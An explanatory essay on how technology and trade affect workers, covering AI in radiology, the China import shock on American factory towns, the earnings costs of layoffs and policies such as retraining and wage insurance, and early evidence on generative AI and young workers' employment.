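In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, said that hospitals should stop training radiologists. He expected the technology to outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Ten years later, hospitals still want radiologists. The average American radiologist earned $571,000 in 2025, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez in *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete*. Training programmes offered a record of about 1,200 places in radiology that year. Dans (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton Could Perhaps Be Right About AI… but Wrong About Radiologists*, writes that demand for radiologists has grown by 26 percent since the forecast and that nearly all of them use AI daily. However, demand can grow faster than employment, especially when training a radiologist takes about a decade.

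Demand for radiologists comes from a growing number of scans. Diagnostic Imaging's *Embracing the Potential of AI in Radiology* (2026) reports that Dr. Phillip Koo wants radiologists to use AI because they have more images to read and too few people to read them. In *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists*, O'Donnell and Jones (2026) put the San Francisco Bay Area's shortage of imaging technicians at 600. Technicians run the scanners but do not interpret the images, so their shortage is better evidence of a rise in scanning than of a need for radiologists.

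AI probably did not cause this growth by making scans cheaper. Insured patients seldom pay the full price, and a hospital that reads scans faster does not have to lower its fees. The elasticity argument may still apply through waiting times, because when scans are queuing for a radiologist, time saved on one goes to the next. Slow training also supports radiologists' pay, because hospitals cannot quickly find more of them. Handloom weavers lacked this protection because anyone could enter their trade.

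According to *Training Radiologists in the Age of AI* (Wu, 2026), AI systems can now spot abnormalities, measure tumours, move urgent scans up the queue and draft an interpretation. Earlier inventions such as the MRI scanner gave radiologists more to interpret, but AI has begun to interpret scans. Radiologists still check its findings against the patient's history, discuss difficult cases with other doctors and, in some branches of the field, carry out procedures. Wu stresses that doctors cannot safely hand over a task unless they understand it well enough to notice when the machine is wrong. This is a problem for trainees, who have traditionally learned by reading the routine scans that AI handles best.

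The law protects some of this work, such as interpreting mammograms, which American rules reserve for qualified physicians. Liability also discourages hospitals from replacing radiologists with software. When a radiologist misses a tumour, the patient can sue, and the radiologist's malpractice insurance may pay. If software issued reports alone, the hospital or the software company would have to accept that risk and find an insurer willing to cover it. Hospitals have good reason to keep radiologists, whatever the law requires, while software still makes mistakes that a radiologist would catch. The legal rules would matter more if the software became reliable enough to work alone.

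A rule that a doctor must approve every scan would not protect every radiologist's job. If AI let each radiologist approve twice as many scans, hospitals could obey the rule with half as many radiologists if the number of scans stayed the same. They would need all their current radiologists only if the number of scans doubled.

Pay may change before employment does. In *Could Autonomous AI Lead to 'Dramatic Shifts in Compensation' for Breast Radiologists?* (2026), Diagnostic Imaging reports Dr. Wendie Berg's warning that breast radiologists' pay could shift sharply because it now depends mainly on how much work they bill for. If software alone handled the quick, normal mammograms, radiologists would be left with the slow, difficult ones. These may need more skill, but a radiologist would read fewer in a day and could earn less unless insurers raised the fee for each.

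## American factory workers after the rise of Chinese imports

American imports from China rose from $26 billion in 1991 to $330 billion in 2007, after adjusting for inflation, and grew fastest after China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001. Over about the same period, the share of working-age Americans with a factory job fell from 12.6 to 8.4 percent. The industries that faced the most Chinese competition, such as furniture, toys, shoes and clothing, clustered in particular areas. Because employers reported their workers' pay to the government, economists can follow the same people for almost twenty years.

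Cheap imports, like automation, displace workers and save customers money. But automation takes over particular tasks and may leave the rest of the factory running. If imports close the factory, the bookkeeper and the canteen cook lose their jobs along with the machine operators. The money customers spend on imports also goes abroad, and it supports American jobs mainly if foreigners use it to buy American products. In 2007, American exports to China were only $57 billion.

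### Measuring how exposed each area was

In *The China Syndrome* (2013), Autor, Dorn and Hanson divided the mainland United States into 722 commuting zones, groups of counties within which people commonly travel to work. They calculated each zone's exposure to Chinese imports with this formula:

ΔIPW_i = Σ_j (L_ij / L_j) × (ΔM_j / L_i)

Here ΔM_j is the growth in American imports from China in industry j, L_ij is the number of people who work in that industry in zone i, L_j is the number who work in it nationwide, and L_i is the total number of workers in the zone. The formula assigns each zone a share of each industry's import growth equal to the zone's share of that industry's workers, adds these amounts across industries, and divides the sum by L_i.

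Suppose imports of Chinese furniture grow by $10 billion and the country has 500,000 furniture workers. A zone with 5,000 of them has 1 percent of the industry's workers, so its share of the new imports is $100 million. If 100,000 people work in the zone, its exposure is $1,000 per worker. Another zone of the same size might have 5,000 people making aircraft parts instead. If China exported no aircraft parts to the United States, that zone's exposure would be zero. Most of the variation in exposure came from differences in what local factories made, rather than in how many factory workers an area had.

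Imports can also grow because Americans want more of a product. That demand helps domestic factories too, which hides some of the harm from competition. The three economists therefore used China's exports to eight other rich countries, including Germany and Japan, to isolate the growth that came from China itself. They also checked for earlier decline and found that in the 1970s and 1980s, factory employment had not fallen noticeably faster in the areas that Chinese imports would later hit.

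For every extra $1,000 of Chinese imports per worker over a decade, the share of working-age people with factory jobs fell by 0.60 percentage points, and the share with any job fell by 0.77 points. Of those 0.77 points, 0.22 were people who became unemployed and 0.55 were people who stopped looking for work or never started. Average weekly pay fell by about 0.8 percent. Pay fell outside manufacturing, probably because former factory workers were competing for those jobs while local shops and services had fewer customers. Average factory pay did not clearly change, possibly because the lowest-paid workers lost their jobs and were no longer counted in the average.

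Many of these areas also faced automation. Factory employment fell faster where more people did routine work that computers could take over, but accounting for this hardly changed the estimated effect of imports. Autor and colleagues could not completely rule out that new technology had weakened labour-intensive industries in all rich countries and so made room for Chinese goods.

### More jobs but a lower employment rate

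*Places versus People*, by Autor and colleagues, linked payroll records from 43 states to census and tax records for 2000 to 2019. It measured exposure in a similar way, but compared the growth in imports with the size of each industry's American market. Its figures compare an area of average exposure with one that was more exposed by a standard deviation, a measure of how widely areas differ. Unless otherwise stated, the figures are percentages of the area's working-age population in 2000.

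By 2010 the more exposed area had lost factory jobs equal to 0.84 percent of that population, and gains in other work had made up about 60 percent of the loss. By 2019 the factory loss had reached 1.38 percent, or about one factory job in seven, but other employment had grown by 3.49 percent, so the area had gained jobs overall.

The employment rate recovered less than the number of jobs. It was 1.36 percentage points lower in 2010 and still 0.98 points lower in 2019, though the margin of error for 2019 just includes zero. The working-age population had grown by an extra 3 to 5 percent, faster than the number of jobs. For example, if 70,000 of an area's 100,000 working-age adults have jobs, adding 2,110 jobs and 4,000 adults lowers the employment rate from 70 to 69.3 percent.

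### Who took the new jobs

The next table breaks down the change in employment between 2000 and 2019. In the rows for people who left, a plus sign means that fewer people left than in an area of average exposure.

| Source of the change | Factory jobs | Other jobs | All jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| People under 18 in 2000 who later started work | −0.75 | +2.43 | +1.68 |
| Adults with no recorded job in 2000 who later found one | −0.07 | +1.11 | +1.04 |
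| Local moves between factory and other jobs | −0.20 | +0.20 | 0 |
| Workers who came from other areas | −0.31 | −0.27 | −0.58 |
| Workers who left for jobs in other areas | +0.14 | +0.15 | +0.29 |
| Workers who left employment | −0.04 | −0.38 | −0.42 |
| Workers who passed the age of 64 | −0.15 | +0.25 | +0.10 |
| Total | −1.38 | +3.49 | +2.11 |

Entrants, shown in the first two rows, account for most of the recovery. Most of the additional young adults who were born in America were Hispanic. Immigrants account for the whole increase in the second row. Former factory workers who moved into other local work account for only 0.20 of the 3.49 points of growth outside manufacturing, or about 6 percent.

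New entrants to the workforce also account for more than half of the fall in factory jobs, because many young people who would once have taken factory jobs never did. The telephone companies had likewise cut their workforce partly by hiring fewer young women.

Health care and education provided the largest share of the new jobs, followed by shops, restaurants and hotels. Of the net gain of 2.11 points, 1.31 were in jobs that paid in the bottom third of the national range for 2000, and only 0.12 were in the top third. Most of the lost factory jobs had been in the middle or top third.

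It is odd that these areas added jobs serving local people after losing their main source of outside income. Autor and colleagues suggest that federal money may partly explain this. As former factory workers grew old there, they brought in Social Security pensions and Medicare, the public health insurance for older people. That money could pay for nurses and carers, and the young families who came to do this work would need schools and shops. The growth in health care and in the number of older residents fits this explanation, but nobody has tested it directly. If it is correct, these areas recovered partly because taxpayers elsewhere supported them.

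### The factory workers of 2000

The study also followed everyone who had a factory job in 2000 and was still under 65 in 2019. Of every 1,000 such workers from an area one standard deviation more exposed to Chinese imports, 12 fewer were still in a local factory in 2019, 16 fewer worked in another area, and 25 more had local jobs outside manufacturing. Overall, 3 fewer had any job, a difference small enough to be due to chance. In 2010, about 10 fewer had a job.

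Most of the lost employment among these workers came back, but their pay recovered more slowly. The table shows how many fewer workers per 1,000 had a job in 2019, and how many fewer earned enough to be in the top third by 2000 standards.

| Earnings in 2000 | Fewer with any job | Fewer in the top third |
|---|---|---|
| Bottom third | 9 | 16 |
| Middle third | 6 | 19 |
| Top third | 1 | 1 |

The differences for workers who began in the top third are too small to distinguish from zero. Those who began in the middle third lost chances of promotion or better pay even if they kept their jobs, since 13 of the 19 who missed the top third were still working in local factories. A table of thirds doesn't show how many dollars anyone lost, or any pay cut that left a worker in the same third. The averages also include people in exposed areas whose own factories never competed with China, so workers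 who were laid off must have lost much more than the averages suggest.

An earlier study, *Trade Adjustment* (2014) by Autor, Dorn and colleagues, measured earnings more directly. It followed people from 1992 to 2007, grouped by the industry they worked in during 1991. Those whose industries later faced the most import growth earned less in total over the period and were more likely to receive public disability benefits. High-wage workers could usually change employers with little loss of earnings and were more likely to leave manufacturing when they did. Low-wage workers tended to move to another manufacturing industry and face Chinese competition again.

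### Why so few people moved away

Workers in the worst-hit areas generally did not move to places with more jobs, as Bertrand (2021) notes in a comment on a later study of the same areas. Economists had expected many to leave. Glaeser (2021), who had been an enthusiast for free trade, admits that he and other economists of the 1990s rarely imagined such lasting regional harm.

By 2019, areas more exposed to Chinese imports had attracted fewer workers from elsewhere and lost fewer to jobs elsewhere. The drop in arrivals equaled 0.58 percent of the initial population, and the drop in departures equaled 0.29 percent. Movement between areas therefore reduced local employment, but only because fewer people arrived. Workers without a four-year degree became less likely to leave for a job elsewhere, while graduates became more likely to.

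Autor and colleagues discuss several possible reasons why people stayed but say they cannot tell from their evidence which are right. Friends and relatives may keep people in a place, and many residents of factory areas were born in the same state. Some could not afford to move. Housing gets cheaper when local incomes fall, which gives people a reason to stay, and homeowners who sell at a low price may not be able to buy in a more prosperous city. The other places a furniture worker might have considered could also have been losing factories. This last idea, from the economists Borusyak, Dix-Carneiro and Kovak, would also help explain why fewer people moved in, if many of those who would otherwise have come lived in other factory towns.

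Age probably mattered as well. In 2000, 52 percent of factory workers were 40 or over, compared with 44 percent of other workers. A 55-year-old has about ten years left to earn back the cost of moving or retraining, while a 25-year-old has forty.

Few of the workers who stayed in the area took the new jobs there, partly because of their qualifications. Seventy-eight percent of factory workers had no four-year degree, whereas graduates accounted for 1.92 of the 2.11 points of net job growth. A laid-off machine operator could not become a teacher or a nurse without years of study. Women had held about a third of factory jobs but took nearly three-quarters of the net gain.

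The jobs that did not need a degree usually paid less, even for the same person. Some industries pay a premium over others for workers of similar ability. In 2000, 84 percent of factory workers were in industries with above-average premiums, compared with 39 percent of other workers. If a factory pays $22 an hour to someone who would earn $18 in a supermarket, that worker loses $4 an hour by switching, however good they are at the new job.

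Workers may also lose the extra pay they had earned through seniority or knowledge of one plant's machines. If this were the main problem, the longest-serving workers should have lost the most, but *Trade Adjustment* reports larger earnings losses among people who had been with their employer for only a short time. This does not rule the explanation out, because factories often lay off their newest workers first. Long-serving workers may have lost more when laid off, but been laid off less often.

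### How many jobs the whole country lost

Economists disagree more about the national effect than about the damage to particular areas. In 2013 Autor and colleagues multiplied their local estimate by the national growth in imports, and concluded that Chinese competition explained 44 percent of the fall in the share of working-age people with factory jobs between 1990 and 2007. Their more cautious estimate, which counted only the import growth they could attribute to China's own rise as an exporter, was 21 percent, or about 1.5 million jobs.

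Both figures rely on the assumption that the gap between more and less exposed areas reflects jobs the country lost. Suppose one area loses 2,000 jobs to imports, while another gains 1,500 because its firms can buy cheaper parts from China. The gap between them is 3,500 jobs, but the country has lost only 500. Comparing areas also misses any benefit that reaches all of them equally, such as lower prices.

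Some economists believe that the national gains were large. Feenstra and colleagues (2019) found that globalisation as a whole, including American exports, had increased factory employment in the 2000s. Autor and colleagues reply that this is hard to reconcile with the steep fall in factory employment in those years, but automation could have removed more factory jobs than trade added. A stronger argument for their view is that American exports to China grew far less than imports from China. Autor, Dorn and Hanson wrote in *The China shock*, a review of the research, that the national job gains that should have offset the losses had yet to appear.

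Bloom and colleagues (2024) raise a different objection. They find that trade shifted employment from factory jobs to other jobs between 1997 and 2007, and that about 40 percent of this shift took place within firms. A company might close a plant in one region and expand its design or sales offices in another. Autor and colleagues accept that firms moved jobs this way, but their records show that few of the factory workers moved with the jobs. The company's total employment could hold steady while workers at the closed plant had to look for work elsewhere.

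Other critics rely on models of the whole economy. Some of these models, such as that of Caliendo and colleagues (2019), assume that workers' moves between regions are important to the long-run adjustment, but the migration records offer little support for that assumption. In *On the Persistence of the China Shock* (2021), Autor, Dorn and Hanson also found that differences in income between areas changed far more than standard trade models predict. Even with a generous allowance for cheaper goods, they found that average real income had fallen in a substantial share of areas. Hanson said in an interview about the paper that the findings do not contradict the claim that free trade raises national output, and that the question is how to keep it from leaving concentrated pockets of hardship.

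## Which laid-off workers recover, and what helps them

Most layoffs probably do little lasting harm. Between 1990 and 2011, American employers laid off an average of 7 percent of their workers each quarter. *Recessions and the Costs of Job Loss* (Davis and von Wachter, 2011) suggests that many of these people, perhaps most, lost little money. The heavy losses fall mainly on people who had held a steady job for years before their employer closed or permanently shrank. Studies of mass layoffs follow only the people who lost their jobs, whereas the studies of towns hit by Chinese imports average over everyone who worked there.

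### Measuring what a layoff costs

To find the cost of a layoff, economists need to estimate what the worker would have earned without it. Suppose a worker earned $40,000 before a layoff and earns $34,000 five years later, while similar workers who kept their jobs have gone from $40,000 to $44,000. The worker's pay has fallen by $6,000, but the layoff has cost $10,000 a year, or 25 percent of the old pay.

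Researchers usually count workers as displaced only if they left a firm while its workforce was shrinking by 30 percent or more. An employer that dismisses one person may have picked its least productive worker, and someone who leaves a healthy firm may have quit.

Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan (1992), in *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers*, did this with records of quarterly pay in Pennsylvania from 1974 to 1986. They studied people who had worked for the same firm for at least six years and left between 1980 and 1986, and compared them with people who stayed. In slightly simplified form, their equation is:

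y_it = α_i + γ_t + βx_it + Σ_k δ_k D^k_it + ε_it

Here y_it is the pay of worker i in quarter t, α_i stands for everything about the worker that never changes, γ_t for whatever affected everyone's pay that quarter, and x_it for age and sex. D^k_it is 1 if the worker left the firm k quarters earlier and 0 otherwise, and ε_it is the part of pay that the rest of the equation does not explain. The main estimate is δ_k, the average gap between actual and expected pay k quarters after the worker left. When k is negative, δ_k is the gap before the worker left.

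Laid-off workers' earnings began to fall below expected levels three years before they lost their jobs, partly because struggling firms were already laying people off temporarily. In their last quarter on the job, workers earned about $1,000 less than expected. Six years after leaving, they were still earning $1,500 a quarter less than expected, a loss equal to 25 percent of their old pay, and their earnings had barely recovered since the third year. People who left firms that were not shrinking lost about half as much at first and caught up within three to five years.

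Laid-off factory workers fared much better if they found another factory job. Six years later, those who did earned 18 to 20 percent less than expected, whether or not they had stayed in the same narrow industry, while those who left manufacturing earned 38 percent less. The new job may not explain all of this difference, because workers whom no other factory would hire might have done badly anywhere.

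*Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers Revisited* (Couch and Placzek, 2010) repeated the Pennsylvania analysis in Connecticut, where earnings losses started at more than 30 percent and were at most 15 percent after six years. Couch and Placzek attribute Pennsylvania's larger losses to the unusually high share of its displaced workers who had drawn unemployment benefits.

The estimated loss also depends on the comparison group. Jacobson and his colleagues compared displaced workers with people who stayed at one firm until 1986. This can overstate the loss, because someone who escapes one round of layoffs may still quit or lose the job in the next. *The Unequal Consequences of Job Loss across Countries* (Bertheau, Acabbi and colleagues, 2022), a study of seven European countries, found that requiring the comparison workers to stay with one employer could double the estimated loss. The choice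 seems to matter less in American data. Davis and von Wachter report that adding people who had left firms without a mass layoff to the comparison group cut the estimate by about a quarter.

The Pennsylvania study is also biased in the other direction. It covers only people with some pay in every calendar year, so it leaves out anyone who never worked again.

Some of the harm goes beyond pay. Davis and von Wachter cite research finding that men who lost steady jobs in Pennsylvania in the early 1980s died at up to twice the normal rate soon afterwards. If the extra risk lasted for life, it would shorten their lives by 1 to 1.5 years. Davis and von Wachter call this a very bad case because the slump there was so deep. They also cite research finding that the sons of men who suffered lasting losses had poorer earnings prospects.

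### How much a strong job market helps

Davis and von Wachter used Social Security records to study American men aged 50 or under who lost long-held jobs in mass layoffs between 1980 and 2005. They added up the men's lost earnings over 20 years, discounting them by 5 percent a year, so that $1,000 lost ten years after the layoff counts as $614. On average, the men lost the equivalent of 1.7 years of their old earnings. The loss depended heavily on the national unemployment rate when they were laid off.

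| Unemployment rate in the year of the layoff | Years of old earnings lost | Share of expected earnings lost |
|---|---|---|
| Under 5% | 1.1 | 9.9% |
| 5 to 5.9% | 1.6 | 10.9% |
| 6 to 6.9% | 1.6 | 10.7% |
| 7 to 7.9% | 2.1 | 14.4% |
| 8% or more | 2.8 | 19.8% |

Men who lost their jobs in a recession earned 39 percent less than expected in the first year, compared with 25 percent less for men who lost theirs in an expansion. Ten to twenty years later, the recession group still earned 15 to 20 percent less than expected, and the expansion group about 10 percent less.

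Using records of West German men, Schmieder, von Wachter and Heining (2022) found in *The Costs of Job Displacement over the Business Cycle and Its Sources* that losses from displacement were more than twice as large in recessions as in booms. Most of the difference arose because men who lost their jobs in a recession tended to end up at firms that paid less. Changes in who lost their jobs, or in which firms were shrinking, explained little of it.

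The bottom row of the American table, for unemployment of 8 percent or more, draws on only about two of the 26 years, both in the early 1980s, when heavy industry was also in trouble. Jacobson and colleagues compared places within Pennsylvania. Unemployment in 1982 and 1983 averaged 13.5 percent in Pittsburgh and 8.5 percent in Philadelphia, and workers displaced around Pittsburgh lost about $700 a quarter more in the long run. But they estimated that if the whole state's job market had been as strong as Philadelphia's, the average long-term loss would have been only 30 percent smaller.

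A strong job market probably helps displaced workers more than anything else in these studies, but even in the best American years they lost about a year's pay. A government that pushes unemployment very low also risks inflation, and it cannot be sure of achieving this in the year a particular industry collapses.

### Which workers find jobs again

The most recent American figures, from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Worker Displacement* (2026), show that between 2023 and 2025, 3.3 million people lost jobs they had held for at least three years, 746,000 more than in the previous survey. When they were surveyed in January 2026, 66.1 percent were working, 18.3 percent were unemployed and 15.7 percent had left the labour force. After the financial crisis, only 49 percent of those displaced between 2007 and 2009 had jobs in January 2010.

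Age made the clearest difference: 72.9 percent of workers aged 25 to 54 were working again, compared with 57.3 percent of those aged 55 to 64 and 38.6 percent of those 65 or over. Rates were similar for men and women and across the main occupational groups, which ranged from 65.2 percent in service work to 69.2 percent in sales and office work. That range is small enough to be due to chance.

Pay looked worse than employment. Among people who had lost a full-time job and found another, about 49 percent earned at least as much as before, down from 62 percent in the previous survey. This figure leaves out people who had no job or could find only part-time work, so it describes the more fortunate. It also sets a low standard for recovery, because someone who earns the same as three years ago counts as recovered even if former colleagues have had raises.

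Davis and von Wachter's longer records show how losses varied with age at the time of the layoff.

| Group | Share of expected earnings lost, layoff in an expansion | Share lost, layoff in a recession |
|---|---|---|
| Men aged 21 to 30 | 7.8% | 22.0% |
| Men aged 31 to 40 | 6.5% | 16.0% |
| Men aged 41 to 50 | 15.1% | 21.9% |
| Men aged 51 to 60 | 23.1% | 31.1% |
| Women aged 21 to 50 | 9.5% | 20.6% |

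Older men lost the largest share, though the method exaggerates the difference. It counts losses over 20 years after the layoff for men up to 40, 15 years for men in their forties and 10 for men in their fifties. Losses are largest at first, so a shorter period gives a higher average. Being young protected men well in an expansion but much less in a recession, when the share that men in their twenties lost nearly tripled.

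### Lower-paying employers and outdated skills

Bertheau and colleagues used the same method to study layoffs in seven countries, mostly between the 1990s and the 2010s. The table compares displaced workers with similar workers who did not lose their jobs. The last column includes only people with jobs.

| Country | Earnings after one year | Earnings after five years | Chance of having a job after five years, in percentage points | Daily pay after five years |
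|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark | −18% | −12% | −4 | −4% |
| Sweden | −20% | −11% | −4 | −8% |
| France | −20% | −12% | −6 | −7% |
| Austria | −39% | −22% | −9 | −12% |
| Portugal | −35% | −24% | −17 | −5% |
| Italy | −40% | −28% | −18 | −7% |
| Spain | −46% | −33% | −16 | −17% |

Southern Europe's large losses came mostly from people who stopped working. In Italy, Spain and Portugal, people permanently leaving the labour market accounted for 75 to 80 percent of the fall in employment, and women were more likely than men to leave. Italians who found new jobs lost about the same share of daily pay as their French counterparts.

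For those who did return to work, much of the pay cut came from moving to an employer that paid less. Economists estimate how much employers pay relative to one another by following people who change jobs. If workers who move from firm A to firm B typically take a 10 percent pay cut, and those who move the other way get a similar rise, then A pays a premium of about 10 percent for the same worker. Five years after a layoff, the share of the fall in daily pay explained by losing such a premium ranged from 35 percent in Spain to 100 percent in Portugal. Schmieder and colleagues also found that it explained most of the fall in Germany.

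A worker's skills may also have gone out of date. Braxton and Taska (2023), in *Technological Change and the Consequences of Job Loss*, used online job advertisements to see which occupations had come to require new skills, and estimated that technological change accounts for 45 percent of the fall in earnings after job loss. Suppose a bookkeeper still uses the one accounting system she learned twenty years ago. Her employer pays her well because she knows how the office runs. When the firm closes, other firms want bookkeepers who can use newer software. She can't get another bookkeeping job, so she takes work as a receptionist for less pay.

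Braxton and Taska measured the change in each occupation by how much employers' demand for computer and software skills grew between 2007 and 2017, and matched this to the federal survey of displaced workers. They report in an online summary of the paper that workers displaced from the fastest-changing occupations lost the most, and that the result came from those who moved to a different occupation. This fits the idea that these workers no longer had the skills for their old line of work. But occupations that adopt new software quickly also differ in other ways, and some may have paid unusually well before the layoff. *When tech replaces jobs* reports that Goldman Sachs economists found a smaller difference. In their estimate, pay on re-employment fell only about 3 percent further for workers displaced by technology.

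The 45 percent should not be added to the share that employers' premiums explain, because the two can overlap. The bookkeeper who becomes a receptionist may also move to a firm that pays all its staff less, and both shares then include the same lost dollars. Schmieder and colleagues found this overlap in Germany, where lower-paying employers accounted for part of the apparent cost of changing occupation or industry.

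### When an occupation shrinks slowly

An occupation can also shrink for decades without mass layoffs. *Individual Consequences of Occupational Decline* (Edin, Evans and colleagues, 2022) followed Swedish workers from 1985 to 2013 to see how this affected their careers. The study used American government handbooks to identify occupations that had lost at least a quarter of their jobs since the mid-1980s and to determine whether technology was a likely cause. It then compared Swedish workers who had been in those occupations in 1985 with people of the same age, sex, education, income and region in other occupations.

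The workers in declining occupations earned about 5 percent less over the whole period and spent about 2 percent less time in work. Compared only with people in similar occupations and industries, they earned about 2 percent less and spent about 1 percent less time in work. Even these figures may be too high, because technology probably raised the pay of some workers in the comparison group.

A 25 percent fall in employment over three decades is only about 1 percent a year, so retirements alone can account for it. Workers who want to leave can look for another job while they still have one. A slow decline also doesn't put hundreds of people into the same local job market in the same week.

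But the Swedish average understates the losses of laid-off workers because, unlike the averages in studies of mass layoffs, it includes people who never lost their jobs. If employers lay off one in five workers in a declining occupation, and each of them loses 15 percent of their career earnings while nobody else loses anything, the average loss is 3 percent, well within the Swedish range. Slow decline probably helps mainly by reducing the number of layoffs. It may do much less for people who are laid off anyway, since Swedish workers displaced in mass layoffs were earning 11 percent less five years later.

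Workers who had been in the lowest-paid third of their occupation in 1985 lost 8 to 11 percent. Economic theory does not obviously predict this. Edin and colleagues give the example of typists who could become cashiers. If typists could change jobs without losing time or money, the best ones should lose the most when demand for typing falls, because few of them would be equally good cashiers, while the worst would lose little by switching. The Swedish results make more sense if less able workers also take longer to find a new job, or if they are laid off while their better-paid colleagues can choose when to leave. In Germany too, low-wage workers tended to suffer larger pay losses after a layoff.

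Sweden's recessions, especially the deep one of the early 1990s, made the losses in declining occupations worse. Even an occupation that shrinks slowly over thirty years may lose many of its workers in two or three recession years.

### What retraining can and cannot repair

If displaced workers lose pay because their skills are out of date, retraining should help, and Braxton and Taska's summary suggests that governments should encourage it. It is less clear how retraining would help workers who lose pay because their old employer was generous. The Pennsylvania factory workers who found jobs in exactly the same industry presumably still had useful skills, yet they earned 20 percent less than expected.

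Retraining is also a better investment for younger workers, because they have more years to earn back the cost. Suppose someone has lost a $50,000 job and could now earn $40,000. A one-year course would cost $50,000 in total, made up of $10,000 in fees and $40,000 in lost wages, and would raise later pay to $45,000. The extra $5,000 a year would take ten years to cover that cost. Ignoring interest, a worker who starts the course at 30 and retires at 65 comes out $120,000 ahead, while one who starts at 55 loses $5,000.

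Retraining costs a worker less in lost wages if they could not have found a job that year anyway. This cost is therefore lowest in a recession, although few employers may be hiring when the worker graduates.

The US government's Trade Adjustment Assistance programme has offered retraining to workers displaced by imports. But university graduates took nearly all the net job growth in the areas hit by Chinese competition, so a course of a few months could not have qualified most former factory workers for those jobs.

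To avoid training people for jobs that do not exist, sector-based programmes choose an industry in which local employers are short of workers and design the course around what those employers want. If the employers pay well, such a programme could replace some of the pay premium that workers lost, as well as the lost skill. However, the number of vacancies limits how many people it can usefully train. If a hospital needs 50 technicians, training 500 people would leave most of them without a post there.

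Sweden has long spent heavily on retraining, and Edin and colleagues cite some evidence that its programmes raise earnings. They think this may partly explain why losses in declining occupations were small. It is unlikely to be the main reason, because retraining accounted for just under a tenth of the working time that people in those occupations lost, or a few weeks per person over 28 years. Edin and colleagues also found similarly modest average losses in the United States, though those estimates are less precise.

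The comparison between countries is equally hard to interpret, because the seven countries studied differ in too many ways to credit any one policy with smaller losses. *Active labour market policies reduce earnings declines following job loss* (2022), a VATT Institute for Economic Research press release about the study, suggests that policies such as job-search help and training could narrow the gaps. Denmark and Sweden, which have generous welfare states, do have small losses, but so does France. The evidence that these policies reduce losses is weaker than the press release's title implies.

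### Wage insurance and other support

Unemployment benefits stop when a displaced worker takes a job, even a badly paid one. Schmieder and colleagues calculate that in Germany benefits replaced only about 25 percent of the earnings displaced workers lost, because so much of the loss came from lower pay in later jobs.

Wage insurance is meant to cover that later loss. It pays people who take a lower-paid job part of the difference between their old and new pay, usually for a limited time. Suppose a scheme pays half the difference for two years. Someone who goes from $50,000 to $40,000 would receive $5,000 a year, or $10,000 in total. A man who had earned $50,000 would lose about $85,000 over 20 years by Davis and von Wachter's average, so the scheme would cover roughly an eighth of his loss. Ten years of payments would cover more than half before discounting, but would cost five times as much.

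The main argument for wage insurance is that it gives people a reason to go back to work quickly. In the published version of the German study, Schmieder, von Wachter and Heining (2023) report that workers who spent longer without a job lost more by moving to lower-paying employers. If time out of work causes part of that loss, a payment that shortens the search could raise a worker's pay for years after the payment ends.

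The same payment could also lead people to accept a worse employer. Suppose a worker who used to earn $50,000 can start at $36,000 now or wait for a job at $44,000. Wage insurance raises pay in the first job to $43,000 and in the second to $47,000, so for two years the advantage of waiting is $4,000 a year instead of $8,000. When the payments stop, a worker who took the first job is back to $36,000. Whether the scheme helps that worker in the long run depends on how likely the better job was to appear and how easily someone in the first job can still move up.

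Advance notice of layoffs costs the government almost nothing, but the latest American survey offers little evidence that it helps workers find new jobs. About 45 percent of long-tenured displaced workers had received written notice, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics found no statistically significant difference in re-employment between them and the rest, whether the cause was a closure, too little work or an abolished position. The comparison does not show whether notice helped people find better-paid jobs, and firms that give notice may differ from those that do not.

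## Workers in jobs exposed to generative AI since 2022

Four years after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, American unemployment was 4.0 percent and companies were announcing far fewer layoffs than in 2025. But employment has fallen among people in their early twenties in occupations such as software development and customer support, where AI can do many of the tasks. Economists disagree about how much of this decline AI has caused.

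### What the national figures can show

American employers cut 6,000 jobs in November 2026, when analysts had expected them to add about 90,000. *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (Rainey, 2026) reports that unemployment still fell, from 4.1 to 4.0 percent, because people left the labour force, which shrank by about 178,000 in the month and by 1 million over the year. The US labour force is roughly 170 million, so if all 178,000 had been looking for work, their departure alone would have lowered the rate by 0.1 points.

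Economists interpret these figures differently. Carl Weinberg of High Frequency Economics thinks that almost everyone who wants a job has one, so employers have few people left to hire. Heather Long of Navy Federal Credit Union sees a "low hire, low fire" market in which employers keep their staff but recruit hardly anyone. Hourly pay had risen 3 percent in a year, less than the 3.7 percent rise in prices. This counts somewhat against Weinberg's explanation, since pay should rise faster than prices if employers are competing for scarce workers.

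An unemployment rate of 4.0 percent is hard to reconcile with mass displacement, but it could easily hide a smaller effect. Goldman Sachs' *The Jobs AI Is Likely to Boost* (April 2026) estimated that AI had eliminated a net 16,000 or so jobs a month over the previous year, enough to raise unemployment by 0.1 percentage points. That adds up to about 192,000 jobs over the year. For comparison, government statisticians removed 78,000 jobs from their September and October figures in a single revision.

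The losses may also come later. Joseph Briggs of Goldman Sachs found that companies have historically waited for downturns to make automation layoffs (Lichtenberg, 2026, *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*). Recessions also worsened workers' losses in declining Swedish occupations. Goldman expects American employers to keep hiring and firing little for another year (Lichtenberg, 2026, *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026*).

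### Fewer young people in exposed occupations

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) looks for smaller effects in the records of ADP, which runs payrolls for firms employing more than 26 million Americans. The August 2026 revision follows a fixed set of ADP's client firms monthly from January 2021 to June 2026. These firms employ between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers, enough to compare them by age and occupation.

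The three economists ranked occupations by AI exposure, using ratings that Eloundou and colleagues published in 2024. A task counts fully if a language model alone could halve the time it takes, and counts half if the model would need extra software to do so. An occupation with ten tasks, four of the first kind and two of the second, scores (4 + 2 × ½) / 10, or 0.5. A high score means AI could save a lot of time. Employers could respond by cutting staff or getting more done.

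Total employment at these firms rose by about 6 percent between November 2022 and June 2026, and by about 4 percent in the most exposed fifth of occupations, so there is no sign of widespread displacement.

Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11 percent in the two-fifths of occupations most exposed to generative AI and grew by about 10 percent in the rest. Employment of young workers in the exposed occupations is therefore 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89/1.10 = 0.81). Almost half of this gap comes from growth in the less exposed occupations rather than from lost jobs. The same calculation gave a gap of 15 percent in July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

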